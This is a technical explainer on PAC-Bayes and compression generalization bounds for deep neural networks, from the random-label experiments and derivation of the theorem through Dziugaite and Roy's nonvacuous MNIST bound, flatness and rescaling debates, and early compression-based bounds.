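# Nonvacuous PAC-Bayes and compression bounds for large neural networks

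## What a generalization bound is, and when it says nothing

A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee that a trained model's error on new data will not exceed some value, which is computed from its error on the training data. Statisticians have proved such bounds for half a century, but for large neural networks the bounds were long useless. A guarantee that the error rate will stay below 1,000 percent, for example, is true of every model. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first informative bound for a deep network with far more weights than training examples. Researchers have since computed bounds for larger image classifiers and for language models with billions of weights.

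Nearly all of these results come from two related techniques, PAC-Bayes bounds and compression bounds. Both rest on a short argument, and much of the later disagreement over what the bounds mean starts from its steps.

### Risk, sample and confidence

Suppose a data source produces images with correct labels, and a model h predicts the label of each image. The model's loss on an example is 0 if the prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong. Its population risk, R(h), is its average loss on new examples from the source. We can't compute R(h) because we don't know the source's distribution, but we can compute the empirical risk, r(h), which is the model's average loss on the n training examples. The generalization gap is R(h) − r(h). A network that makes no errors on the training examples and mislabels 11 percent of new images has a gap of 11 percentage points.

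Bounds on R(h) in terms of r(h) usually assume that the training examples and new examples are all drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If a hospital trains a classifier on scans from one machine, the bound doesn't cover scans from a different machine. Words in a text aren't independent, because each word depends on the words before it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats whole documents as the independent draws.

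Even under this assumption, the sample might be unrepresentative by chance, so every bound comes with a confidence parameter δ, the accepted chance of drawing a misleading sample, typically 0.05. The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. This probability does not measure how plausible the model is. The "PAC" in PAC-Bayes stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence set by δ.

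A bound is vacuous if it is no better than random guessing. With ten equally common classes, random guessing has an error rate of 90 percent. For language models, Lotfi and colleagues set the threshold at the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models predict), that loss is about 15.6 bits per token. A vacuous bound is still a correct theorem, but random guessing would also satisfy it.

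### Why counting weights fails

If someone picks a model before looking at the data, the training sample works like an opinion poll, and 60,000 examples are enough to estimate the model's risk to within half a percentage point. The same estimate is unreliable for a trained model, because the optimizer searches an enormous set of candidates for one that does well on this sample, and in a large enough set some will do well by luck. For example, if a million models label ten images by flipping coins, about a thousand will get all ten right.

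The classical remedy is to measure how easily the whole set of candidate models can fit data by luck. A class of models shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling those points 0 or 1, some model in the class produces exactly that labeling. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. If the VC dimension is finite, the generalization gap shrinks for all models in the class at once as the sample grows, a property called uniform convergence. The guarantee is informative only when the sample is large compared with the VC dimension.

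For neural networks, the VC dimension is usually too large for the VC bound to be nonvacuous. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) covers ReLU networks, in which each unit passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. It proves that with W weights in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension grows as W·L·log W for any depth found in practice, which is faster than the number of weights. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Dziugaite and Roy note that 72 units in a fully connected first layer already make the VC bound vacuous. With 784 pixels per image, that layer has 56,448 weights, nearly one for each training image, and networks used in practice are far bigger.

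The number of parameters is also unreliable as a rough guide to capacity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single adjustable parameter α but an infinite VC dimension, because curves that oscillate fast enough can shatter sets of points of any size.

One might still hope that a network's nominal capacity overstates its real one. Perhaps stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time, only ever reaches some small and simple corner of the class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this with an experiment that has shaped the field since. They took two standard image sets, CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in ten classes)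 and ImageNet (1,281,167 training images in a thousand classes), and replaced every training label with one chosen at random. Then they trained ordinary networks on the result, with the settings they had used for the true labels. These are the accuracies with data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (the usual measures against overfitting) all switched off:

| Network and data | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
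|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The CIFAR-10 networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. They fitted random labels almost perfectly, even though those labels had no relation to the images, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On new images they did no better than chance. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks again fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share corrupted, so the networks were learning from the remaining correct labels while also memorizing the corrupted ones.

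A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training method and the sample size gives the same number for the true labels as for the random ones. The gap with random labels is 90 points, so a valid bound of this type must be at least 90 points for the true labels too, where the best of these CIFAR-10 networks had a gap of about 14. Measures against overfitting don't explain why these networks generalize either, since the Inception network reached 85.75 percent test accuracy without augmentation or weight decay and only 89.05 percent with both. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it, that is about 102,000 weights, a small fraction of what their networks had.

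Some bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. Dziugaite and Roy found that the best of these they examined were also vacuous for networks trained by SGD on real data.

The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the particular model that training produced, and therefore on the training labels. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that generalization never required rethinking, because such bounds had been available for decades.

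### A separate charge for each model

The simplest such bound needs only a list of models, which may be infinite so long as one can number its entries.

Start with one model h, fixed before anyone sees the data. Its losses on the n training examples are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R(h). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such numbers can stray from the mean:

Pr[ R(h) > r(h) + s ] ≤ e^(−2ns²)

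Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for s shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk R(h) is at most r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ). For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.005, or half a percentage point, as in the opinion poll.

To extend the bound to the whole list, we divide δ among the models before seeing the data, giving each h a share P(h), with shares that add up to at most 1. We then apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model with P(h)·δ in place of δ. A model with a smaller share gets a larger added term, because its bound must hold with higher confidence.

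Then use the union bound: the chance that at least one of several bad events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Here the sum is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ( ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ ) / 2n )

and because the inequality holds for all of them together, it holds for the one that training selects, whatever the training method was. If the loss has a range other than 0 to 1, one multiplies the square root by that range.

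If M models each get an equal share of 1/M, the term ln 1/P(h) becomes ln M, and the result is the textbook uniform bound, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives a small case with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, in which the best classifier errs on 26 percent of the examples. The penalty is just under 6.2 percentage points, so that classifier's true error rate is at most 32.2 percent. Unequal shares allow a longer list of models, even an infinite one, but models with small shares get larger penalties.

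P is called a prior, but the proof doesn't require it to reflect which models are likely to be true. McAllester, who proved the early PAC-Bayes theorems, stresses in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) that the argument assumes no relation between the prior and the distribution of the data. Wilson adds that the prior need not contain the truth and that the training method need not use the prior. A badly chosen P makes the bound looser but still valid. The only requirement is that P be fixed before seeing the data. Otherwise, someone could train a network, then set P(h) = 1 for it, and "prove" a gap of half a point for any network, including the Inception network trained on random labels.

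Codes turn this into something one can compute. Write every model on the list as a string of bits, using a prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and let L(h) be the length of h's codeword. A codeword of length L lays claim to a fraction 2^(−L) of all infinite bit strings, namely those that start with it. In a prefix-free code no two codewords claim the same string, so the fractions add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as shares. Put P(h) = 2^(−L(h)), and the bound becomes

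R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ( L(h)·ln 2 + ln 1/δ ) / 2n )

This is a compression bound, which adds a penalty for the length of the model's description to the training error. Conversely, any prior P can be turned into a prefix-free code that gives each model h a codeword of log₂ 1/P(h) bits, rounded up.

### Sixty thousand images

A network with a million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has a code length of 32 million bits. With 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is √( (32,000,000 × 0.693 + 3) / 120,000 ), or about 13.6. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous. Storing each weight as a single bit would only reduce the penalty to 2.4. At 32 bits per weight, reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples.

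The other way to get to 0.1 is to keep the 60,000 examples and shorten the code. Solving for L(h) gives about 1,730 bits, or 216 bytes, which is roughly the length of a long English sentence. The code has to describe a million weights in that space, and the resulting model must still classify images well, because r(h) in the formula is its training error. Demanding more confidence loosens the bound only slightly. Tightening δ from 0.05 to one in a million has the same effect as adding 16 bits to the code.

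Alquier gives a similar example with a two-layer network for images of 100 by 100 pixels, in which all 1,000,100 weights are either +1 or −1. For 10,000 images, the formula gives a penalty of about 5.9 (the tutorial has 13.58, which looks like a mistake). For a million images, the penalty falls to 0.59. This is below 1, but the bound is still vacuous because random guessing between the two classes has an error rate of only 0.5.

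### The PAC-Bayes theorem

A network's weights are real numbers, so specifying them exactly would take infinitely many bits. It would also waste bits, because a good setting of the weights usually has many others near it that perform about as well. PAC-Bayes bounds therefore use a distribution over models. We fix a prior P before seeing the data, choose a posterior Q afterwards, and draw a model at random from Q for each prediction. R(Q) and r(Q) denote the average population and empirical risk of a model drawn from Q.

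The penalty now depends on the KL divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) over models drawn from Q. It is zero when Q and P are the same and grows as Q concentrates on models with low probability under P. If Q is P restricted to some set of good models, the divergence is ln 1/P(set), which depends on the total prior probability of the set rather than that of any single member. For example, a million models with codewords of 1,750 bits each have a total prior probability of about 2^(−1,730). If Q draws uniformly from them, the divergence is about 1,730 bits, 20 fewer than if Q always picked the same one.

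McAllester's form of the theorem, as *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) gives it, is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2 ) / (2n − 1) )

The small constants vary between statements of the bound. Alquier gives an earlier version with larger constants, but the difference matters little once the divergence is in the thousands.

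John Langford and Matthias Seeger's form replaces the plain difference between the two risks with a better yardstick. Let kl(q‖p) be the KL divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities q and p, that is, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Then, again for all Q at once,

kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) ) / (n − 1)

The bound is the largest R(Q) that satisfies the inequality. It has no simple formula, so Dziugaite and Roy find it numerically with Newton's method.

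The gain is greatest when training error is close to zero, as it often is for neural networks. Put all of Q on a single model from a countable list; the divergence is then ln 1/P(h), or L(h)·ln 2. If that model makes no training errors, the inequality reduces to R(h) ≤ 1 − e^(−c), where c is the right-hand side. The code of 1,730 bits that gave a penalty of 10 points in the earlier formula now certifies an error rate of 2.0 percent. (For a single model, *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) shows that a direct union bound does slightly better still, but with 60,000 examples the difference in the right-hand side is about 0.0001.)

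The quantity 1 − e^(−c) never reaches 1, so even the network with 32 million bits gets a bound just below 100 percent. A natural test of whether the bound is vacuous is therefore to compare it with guessing. For ten equally common classes, guessing errs 90 percent of the time, and the bound drops below that when c drops below ln 10, which happens at a code length of about 199,300 bits, or 25 kilobytes. Writing out 60,000 labels at log₂ 10 bits each takes about as many bits. So for a model without training errors, the bound becomes informative at almost exactly the point where the model's code is shorter than the list of labels it reproduces. Barring a fluke, random labels have no description shorter than the list itself, so a network that fits all of them cannot have a short code. Its bound is vacuous, as it must be for a network that errs 90 percent of the time on new data.

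### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses a technique called change of measure, which Alquier presents in a version due to Olivier Catoni. For a fixed model h and any λ > 0, the exponential form of Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average of e^(λ(R(h) − r(h))) over possible samples is at most e^(λ²/8n). The same bound holds after also averaging over models drawn from P, and the two averages can be taken in either order because P does not depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the average over P is at most e^(λ²/8n)/δ.

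So far Q has played no part. It enters through a formula of Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, which holds for any bounded function f and any distribution Q:

(average of f under Q) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of e^f under P )

The divergence is the price of moving the average from P to Q. Taking f = λ(R(h) − r(h)) and dividing by λ gives

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/8n + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln 1/δ ) / λ

for every Q simultaneously, since the random part of the argument was over before Q appeared. The best λ would turn the last two terms into √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln 1/δ) / 2n ), which is McAllester's form without its extra logarithm. But the best λ depends on Q, and the proof requires a λ fixed in advance. Trying a grid of values brings back a logarithmic term. The Langford–Seeger form follows from the same steps, with n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)) in place of λ(R(h) − r(h)).

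### A posterior that need not be Bayesian

In PAC-Bayes, the posterior Q can be any distribution over models, including one found by an optimizer. It doesn't have to be the Bayesian posterior, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihood (the probability that each model gives to the observed data). In practice, Q is often a Gaussian centered on the weights that SGD reached.

Bayes' rule is a special case. For a fixed λ, the Q that minimizes Catoni's bound is proportional to P(h)·e^(−λr(h)) and is called the Gibbs posterior. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and λ = n, then e^(−λr(h)) is the likelihood and the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. The smallest value of r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/n is then the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, divided by n. The marginal likelihood is the probability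 that a model drawn from the prior produces the training data, and Bayesians have long used it to compare models. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) sets out this equivalence. It also extends the theorem to unbounded losses, because the logarithmic loss grows without limit as the probability given to the correct answer approaches zero.

### Any compressor will do

We still have to choose a prior for a real network. A uniform prior over all settings of the weights makes the bound count every bit of every weight, with the results above. Another choice, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964, favors models that short programs can produce. The Kolmogorov complexity K(h) of a model h is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, in a fixed programming language whose programs form a prefix-free code. The Solomonoff prior gives each model a weight of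 about 2^(−K(h)). A network with a million weights that follow a regular pattern can have a short program, and so a large share of the prior. Researchers usually take the network's architecture as given, so the program's length counts only the information that distinguishes the network from others with the same architecture.

Nobody can compute K(h), because no procedure finds the shortest program in general. For a bound this does no harm, since one needs only an upper limit on the penalty, and every program that produces the model supplies one. Take any compression scheme fixed in advance and let C(h) be the size of the compressed network in bits. The compressed file, together with a note of how long it is, makes a program. Lotfi and colleagues therefore use

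ln 1/P(h) ≤ C(h)·ln 2 + 2 ln C(h)

where the second term pays for the note and comes to about 22 bits for a file of 216 bytes. The decompressor itself belongs to the language or to the architecture, and everyone shares it. Wilson reduces the procedure to a recipe: train a network with any optimizer, measure its training loss, measure the size of its stored file, and put both numbers into the formula. A better compressor gives a better bound on the same terms, as long as nobody tailored it to the network after training. How much the choice of language matters, and whether this prior deserves its reputation as a neutral standard of simplicity, are matters of dispute.

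### Two readings of a small number

A nonvacuous compression bound requires a network that fits its data and has a short description, and these properties may explain why networks generalize. The Occam-style Bayesian account holds that architecture and training together act like a prior that favours simple functions and is updated on the data. Wilson describes this combination as a flexible set of models with a soft preference for low Kolmogorov complexity, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* attributes such a bias to the networks themselves. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) cites evidence that the probability of SGD reaching a given function is close to that function's probability under Bayesian inference.

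The rival reading is that the bounds describe a success after the fact. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove that a good bound is possible only if the prior already puts enough weight on models that perform well. They conclude that PAC-Bayes, as used in deep learning, "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight". Sterkenburg and colleagues make the slightly different point that compression bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the world that no theorem guarantees.

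## A randomized network on MNIST, 2001 to 2017

The first nonvacuous bound for a large network uses an idea from the early 1990s. If a network still works with noise added to its weights, then a rough description of those weights is enough, and it takes few bits.

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, framed this as a communication problem. A sender knows the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, while a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights and its errors on the training set. Together these let the receiver work out the correct outputs. By the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one with the shortest total message.

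Hinton and van Camp gave each weight a Gaussian distribution Q instead of a single value, to avoid encoding it more precisely than necessary. The sender uses random bits to pick an exact value w from Q, then encodes w with another Gaussian, P, that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. The receiver ends up with the full training set, so it can rerun the learning algorithm, recover Q, and work out which random bits the sender used. Because the receiver gets these bits without a separate message, their length is subtracted from the length of the code for w. That code has length log 1/P(w) plus a constant for the precision of w, and the recovered bits have length log 1/Q(w) plus the same constant. The average difference is KL(Q‖P), which later became the penalty in the PAC-Bayes theorem.

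Hinton and van Camp used the method to train a network with 521 weights on 105 peptide molecules, to predict how effective each molecule was. On 420 other molecules, its squared error was 28.6 percent of the error from always guessing the mean. The figure was 31.7 percent with ordinary weight decay and 96.7 percent with no noise or penalty. They computed no bound, and they fitted P to the weights during training, which the PAC-Bayes theorem doesn't allow. They also called it "a serious embarrassment" that the shortest message of all came from a network that predicted no better than the mean.

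Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, gave the idea a geometric form. Many weights at a flat minimum of the training error can be specified less precisely than at a sharp one, where a small change in the weights raises the error a lot. Their algorithm searches for the weights at the center of the largest possible box in which the training error stays tolerable. The negative logarithm of the box's volume gives the number of bits needed to specify the weights. They tested the algorithm on a noisy problem where the lowest possible error rate is 9.27 percent. Ten networks trained this way came within 0.25 percentage points of that limit, while ten ordinary networks were 1.1 to 1.4 points above it. Their better-known 1997 article also equates flatness with the size of the surrounding region in which the error hardly changes, as Dinh, Pascanu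 and colleagues (2017) explain in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*.

### Two hidden units

Langford and Caruana (2001), in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, derived a bound from a network's tolerance to noise in its weights. They first trained a network in the usual way. Then, for each weight, they searched for the amount of Gaussian noise that lowered training accuracy by a set amount, either 1 or 5 percentage points, while the other weights stayed fixed. Noise on every weight at once lowers accuracy more than noise on one, so they scaled all the variances by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy matched the target. The resulting distribution over weights was their posterior Q, and their prior was a Gaussian centered on zero.

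The networks had two hidden units. One training set had 100 artificial examples, and the other had 200 examples from Adult, a standard set of census records. The bounds were nonvacuous and two to three orders of magnitude below the best bounds then available for the networks without noise. On Adult, the noise raised the true error rate by only about half a point, although Langford and Caruana had allowed the training error to rise by a full point.

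The method fails in large networks. According to Dziugaite and Roy, the main reason is that a single weight among hundreds of thousands often has almost no effect on the training error. Testing weights one at a time therefore suggests that nearly all of them tolerate enormous noise, and does not show which ones matter in combination. The common factor then has to compensate by shrinking every variance by the same proportion, even for weights the network does not need, and needlessly small variances increase the KL divergence.

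### The bound as a training objective

Dziugaite and Roy replaced the search with gradient descent. They began with a network that SGD had trained to near-perfect accuracy, gave each weight a variance, and adjusted the weights and variances together to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound.

Their prior P is a Gaussian with the same variance v for every weight, centered on the random weights w₀ from which training started. This is allowed because w₀ is generated randomly, independently of the data. Dziugaite and Roy report that centering on w₀ gave much better bounds than the seemingly more natural choice of zero. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's function unchanged, so a layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent orderings. A prior centered on zero treats all of them alike, but random initialization already favors one, and SGD probably doesn't undo much of that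 choice. Keeping a symmetric prior and spreading Q over all the orderings could have reduced the KL divergence by up to ln 600!, or about 3,240 nats, but they judged the computation intractable.

The posterior Q is a Gaussian with its own mean w and variance s for each weight. The KL divergence is then a sum over the weights, to which each one contributes

½ · [ s/v − 1 − ln(s/v) + (w − w₀)²/v ]

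This is zero when w = w₀ and s = v. Weights that aren't needed for the task therefore add nothing to the penalty if the optimizer returns them to their prior distributions, so a network with a million weights can still have a small penalty.

The quantity to minimize is

(average surrogate loss under Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + 2 ln j + ln(π²n/6δ) ) / (2(n − 1)) )

where j is a whole number that identifies the prior's variance. The surrogate is the logistic loss, a smooth function that is never smaller than the 0–1 loss. Gradient descent can't use the error rate itself, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it exactly as it was. At each step, the algorithm draws random noise, adds it to the weights in proportion to their current standard deviations, computes the gradient for that one noisy network, and updates w, s and v. Dziugaite and Roy ran 200,000 such steps.

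The best v depends on the data, but the prior must not depend on them. They therefore fixed a list of candidates in advance, v = 0.1·e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gave the j-th candidate a share 6δ/(π²j²) of the permitted failure probability. These shares add up to δ, so by the union bound the guarantees for all the candidates hold together, and they could pick the best candidate after seeing the data. For e^(−6), the value at which they started the optimization, j is about 370 and the choice of v adds about 12 nats, while the weights contribute thousands. The optimizer treats v as continuous, and the final step rounds it to a value on the list.

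To get a valid bound at the end, they switched from the surrogate loss back to the error rate. The average training error over all networks in Q has no formula, so they drew 150,000 networks from Q, measured their average error, and added a small margin for sampling error. They then solved the Langford–Seeger inequality numerically, which gives a guarantee that holds with probability 0.965. For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the average training error is 2.8 percent and the right-hand side of the inequality is about 0.094. Solving numerically gives a bound of 16.1 percent, compared with 24.5 percent from the square-root formula.

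### Results on true and random labels

The data were 55,000 training images from MNIST, with the ten digits merged into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, so random guessing is wrong about half the time. All the networks were fully connected. The table shows the results, where "noisy" means networks drawn from Q.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, SGD | Training error, noisy | Test error, noisy | KL divergence (nats) | Bound |
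|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135.2% |

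For the true labels, every bound is far below 50 percent. In the first network, the divergence of 5,144 nats is about 7,400 bits, or one bit for every 63 weights. The penalty grows slowly with network size, since the divergence rises by less than half between the smallest and largest networks while the number of weights rises more than sevenfold. But the SGD networks' test error stays flat or falls as size increases, so the largest network has the worst bound even though its test error is among the lowest.

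The bounds are also loose. Testing the same noisy networks on held-out images can guarantee an error rate of about 3 percent with much less work, so the PAC-Bayes bound was no use as a certificate of performance. Later researchers got much closer to the test error by learning the prior from part of the data. The original bound was interesting because it came entirely from the training set, and so from some property of the solution that training had found.

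As a check, Dziugaite and Roy trained the 600-unit network on labels chosen by coin flips until its training error was 0.7 percent, then optimized the bound as before. The divergence was 39 times as large as for the true labels. It was also more than five times the roughly 38,100 nats needed to write out all 55,000 random binary labels, which Q had only partly memorized. The figure of 135.2 percent is the square-root penalty alone, and is vacuous, as it should be. Unlike a bound based on the architecture, this one distinguishes a network that has learned from one of the same design that has memorized.

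The optimizer didn't find the best bound for the random labels, however. If it had moved Q back to the prior instead of fitting the labels, the training error would have risen to 50 percent, the divergence would have fallen to almost zero, and the bound would have been about 52 percent, which Dziugaite and Roy remark would have been the ideal outcome. A large bound from this method can therefore result from a poor search as well as a poor network.

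### What the bound covers

The 16.1 percent bound applies to a randomized classifier that draws fresh weights from Q for each image, not to the network that SGD produced. It also bounds the average error of networks drawn once from Q and then kept, but not the error of each one. The bound would still hold if a third of the networks in Q had error rates near 48 percent and the rest made no errors. Because any single setting of the weights has probability zero under Q, the theorem does not limit the original network's error rate at all. The original network did better on the test set, with an error of 1.8 percent against 3.4 percent for the randomized classifier, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Dziugaite and Roy write that getting back to a deterministic network may require additional structure.

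Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis was that SGD finds good solutions only where many nearly as good ones surround them. The posteriors are fairly direct evidence that such regions exist. In the first network, 471,000 weights vary at random at once, and the training error is still only 2.8 percent. But the optimizer spent 200,000 steps moving the center of the region and shaping the noise, and the bounds would have been looser if the center had stayed at the SGD weights. To see how far the center had shifted, they drew 10,000 networks from Q and measured distances from the center, scaling each weight by its own noise. For every network trained on true labels, the SGD weights were closer to the center than any of the draws. This is a weak test, because in so many dimensions practically all draws lie at about the same large distance from the center. Still, the center moved much farther with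 random labels.

Dziugaite and Roy left open whether SGD tends to reach flat regions. They cite Keskar and colleagues, who found that SGD with large batches tends to end in sharper minima and generalize worse. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that several other groups could offset the effect of batch size by changing the learning rate, which makes that evidence harder to interpret.

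### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues argued that most definitions of flatness can't explain generalization in ReLU networks. Multiplying the input to a ReLU unit by a positive factor α also multiplies its output by α. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden layer by α and dividing all the weights out of it by α therefore leaves the network's function and test error unchanged.

The curvature of the loss does change, with its second derivatives with respect to the first set of weights growing by a factor of 1/α², or 10,000 for α = 0.01. Those weights are now a hundred times smaller, so noise of a given size does much more harm. Any minimum with some curvature can therefore be rescaled into an arbitrarily sharp one that generalizes equally well. Measuring the volume of the flat region, much like the 1997 definition, doesn't solve the problem. Dinh and colleagues proved that for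 a network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite around every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure.

One reply is to include the scale of the weights in the flatness measure. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights, which cancels the effect of rescaling a whole layer. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* argues that rescaling individual neurons can still change flatness measures.

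Another reply is to look for flatness that rescaling can't produce. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, study regions of weight space where the weights can move in straight lines, in many directions at once, while the outputs on a set of training images stay the same or nearly the same. Rescaling by a varying factor traces a curve, so it generally doesn't create such regions. They found large ones in ReLU networks trained on MNIST. In one example, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far before the outputs changed as they could in a generic direction. That distance still depends on the scale of the weights, but the number of dimensions doesn't, because rescaling by a fixed factor turns each region into another with the same dimension.

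Rescaling can greatly change the value of a PAC-Bayes bound, though the bound remains valid because the theorem holds for every Q and a rescaled Q has the same risk. Dinh and colleagues note that a change of parameters doesn't affect the KL divergence, which is true if the prior and posterior are transformed together. If only the posterior is rescaled, the divergence changes. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single hidden unit and two weights, a prior centered on zero, and noise proportional to each weight. If both weights and the prior's standard deviation are 1, the divergence is 1 nat. Multiplying one weight by 100 and dividing the other by 100 raises it to about 9,999 nats for the same function. So "flat" in Dziugaite and Roy's result means flat relative to a prior with a particular center and width.

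Every rescaled version of Q gives a valid bound on the same risk, so one can use the version that gives the tightest bound. Ideally, one would measure the divergence between distributions over functions, where all equivalent weights count as one, but this can't be computed. Rouchouse and colleagues also considered an intermediate description of the network by the products of weights along its paths. The divergence for this description is never larger than in weight space, but it is also intractable, because products of Gaussian weights aren't Gaussian and different paths share weights. They instead looked for the best fixed scaling factor for each hidden unit. For a Gaussian prior centered on zero, they proved that exactly one set of factors is best and that adjusting one unit at a time converges to it.

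Rouchouse and colleagues tested rescaling on fully connected networks for MNIST with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 5.2 million weights. Rescaling typically cut the divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half, as expected when the penalty grows with the square root of the divergence. Some vacuous bounds became nonvacuous, though they count any bound below 100 percent as nonvacuous, which is an easier standard than beating a random guess among ten classes.

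The starting point was also easier to improve on than Dziugaite and Roy's. In these experiments, Q was centered on the trained weights, with the same amount of noise on every weight and no further optimization. Dziugaite and Roy optimized a Gaussian with one variance per weight. Rescaling such a Gaussian gives another of the same kind, so their optimizer could already choose any rescaled version.

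## Image classifiers compressed to a few kilobytes, 2018 to 2022

Dziugaite and Roy's bound covers a network that draws new weights for every image. A compression bound can cover a single fixed network, but only if a short description of it can be found. A million weights take up about 4 megabytes, while the bound for MNIST is informative only if the description is under about 25 kilobytes. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers compressed classifiers enough to get informative bounds, first for MNIST and ImageNet and then for most other standard image sets. The best bound for CIFAR-10 came from a classifier compressed to 1.2 kilobytes.

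### Noise that fades from layer to layer

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) began by training VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They then added Gaussian noise a tenth as large as the input to the input of one layer, and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. The relative change shrank quickly from layer to layer. Earlier bounds had assumed that every layer amplifies an error by the most its weights allow, and the product of these factors over many layers is enormous. In a trained network, each layer's weights align with the inputs it receives, so they amplify the signal much more than random noise.

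Arora and colleagues measured this alignment with a quantity they called the layer cushion. For a layer with weight matrix A, the cushion μ is the largest number for which

μ · ‖A‖ · ‖x‖ ≤ ‖Ax‖

holds for the layer's input x on every training example. Here ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The larger the cushion, the less noise the layer passes on relative to the signal.

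A large cushion makes a layer compressible. Before seeing the data, the compression algorithm draws k random matrices with entries of +1 and −1. It multiplies each one entry by entry with the layer's weight matrix A, adds up the products, and stores only the resulting k sums. To rebuild the layer, it multiplies each random matrix by its sum and averages the results. The error in the rebuilt layer behaves much like Gaussian noise, and the later layers dampen it. The random matrices add nothing to the length of the description because they do not depend on the data.

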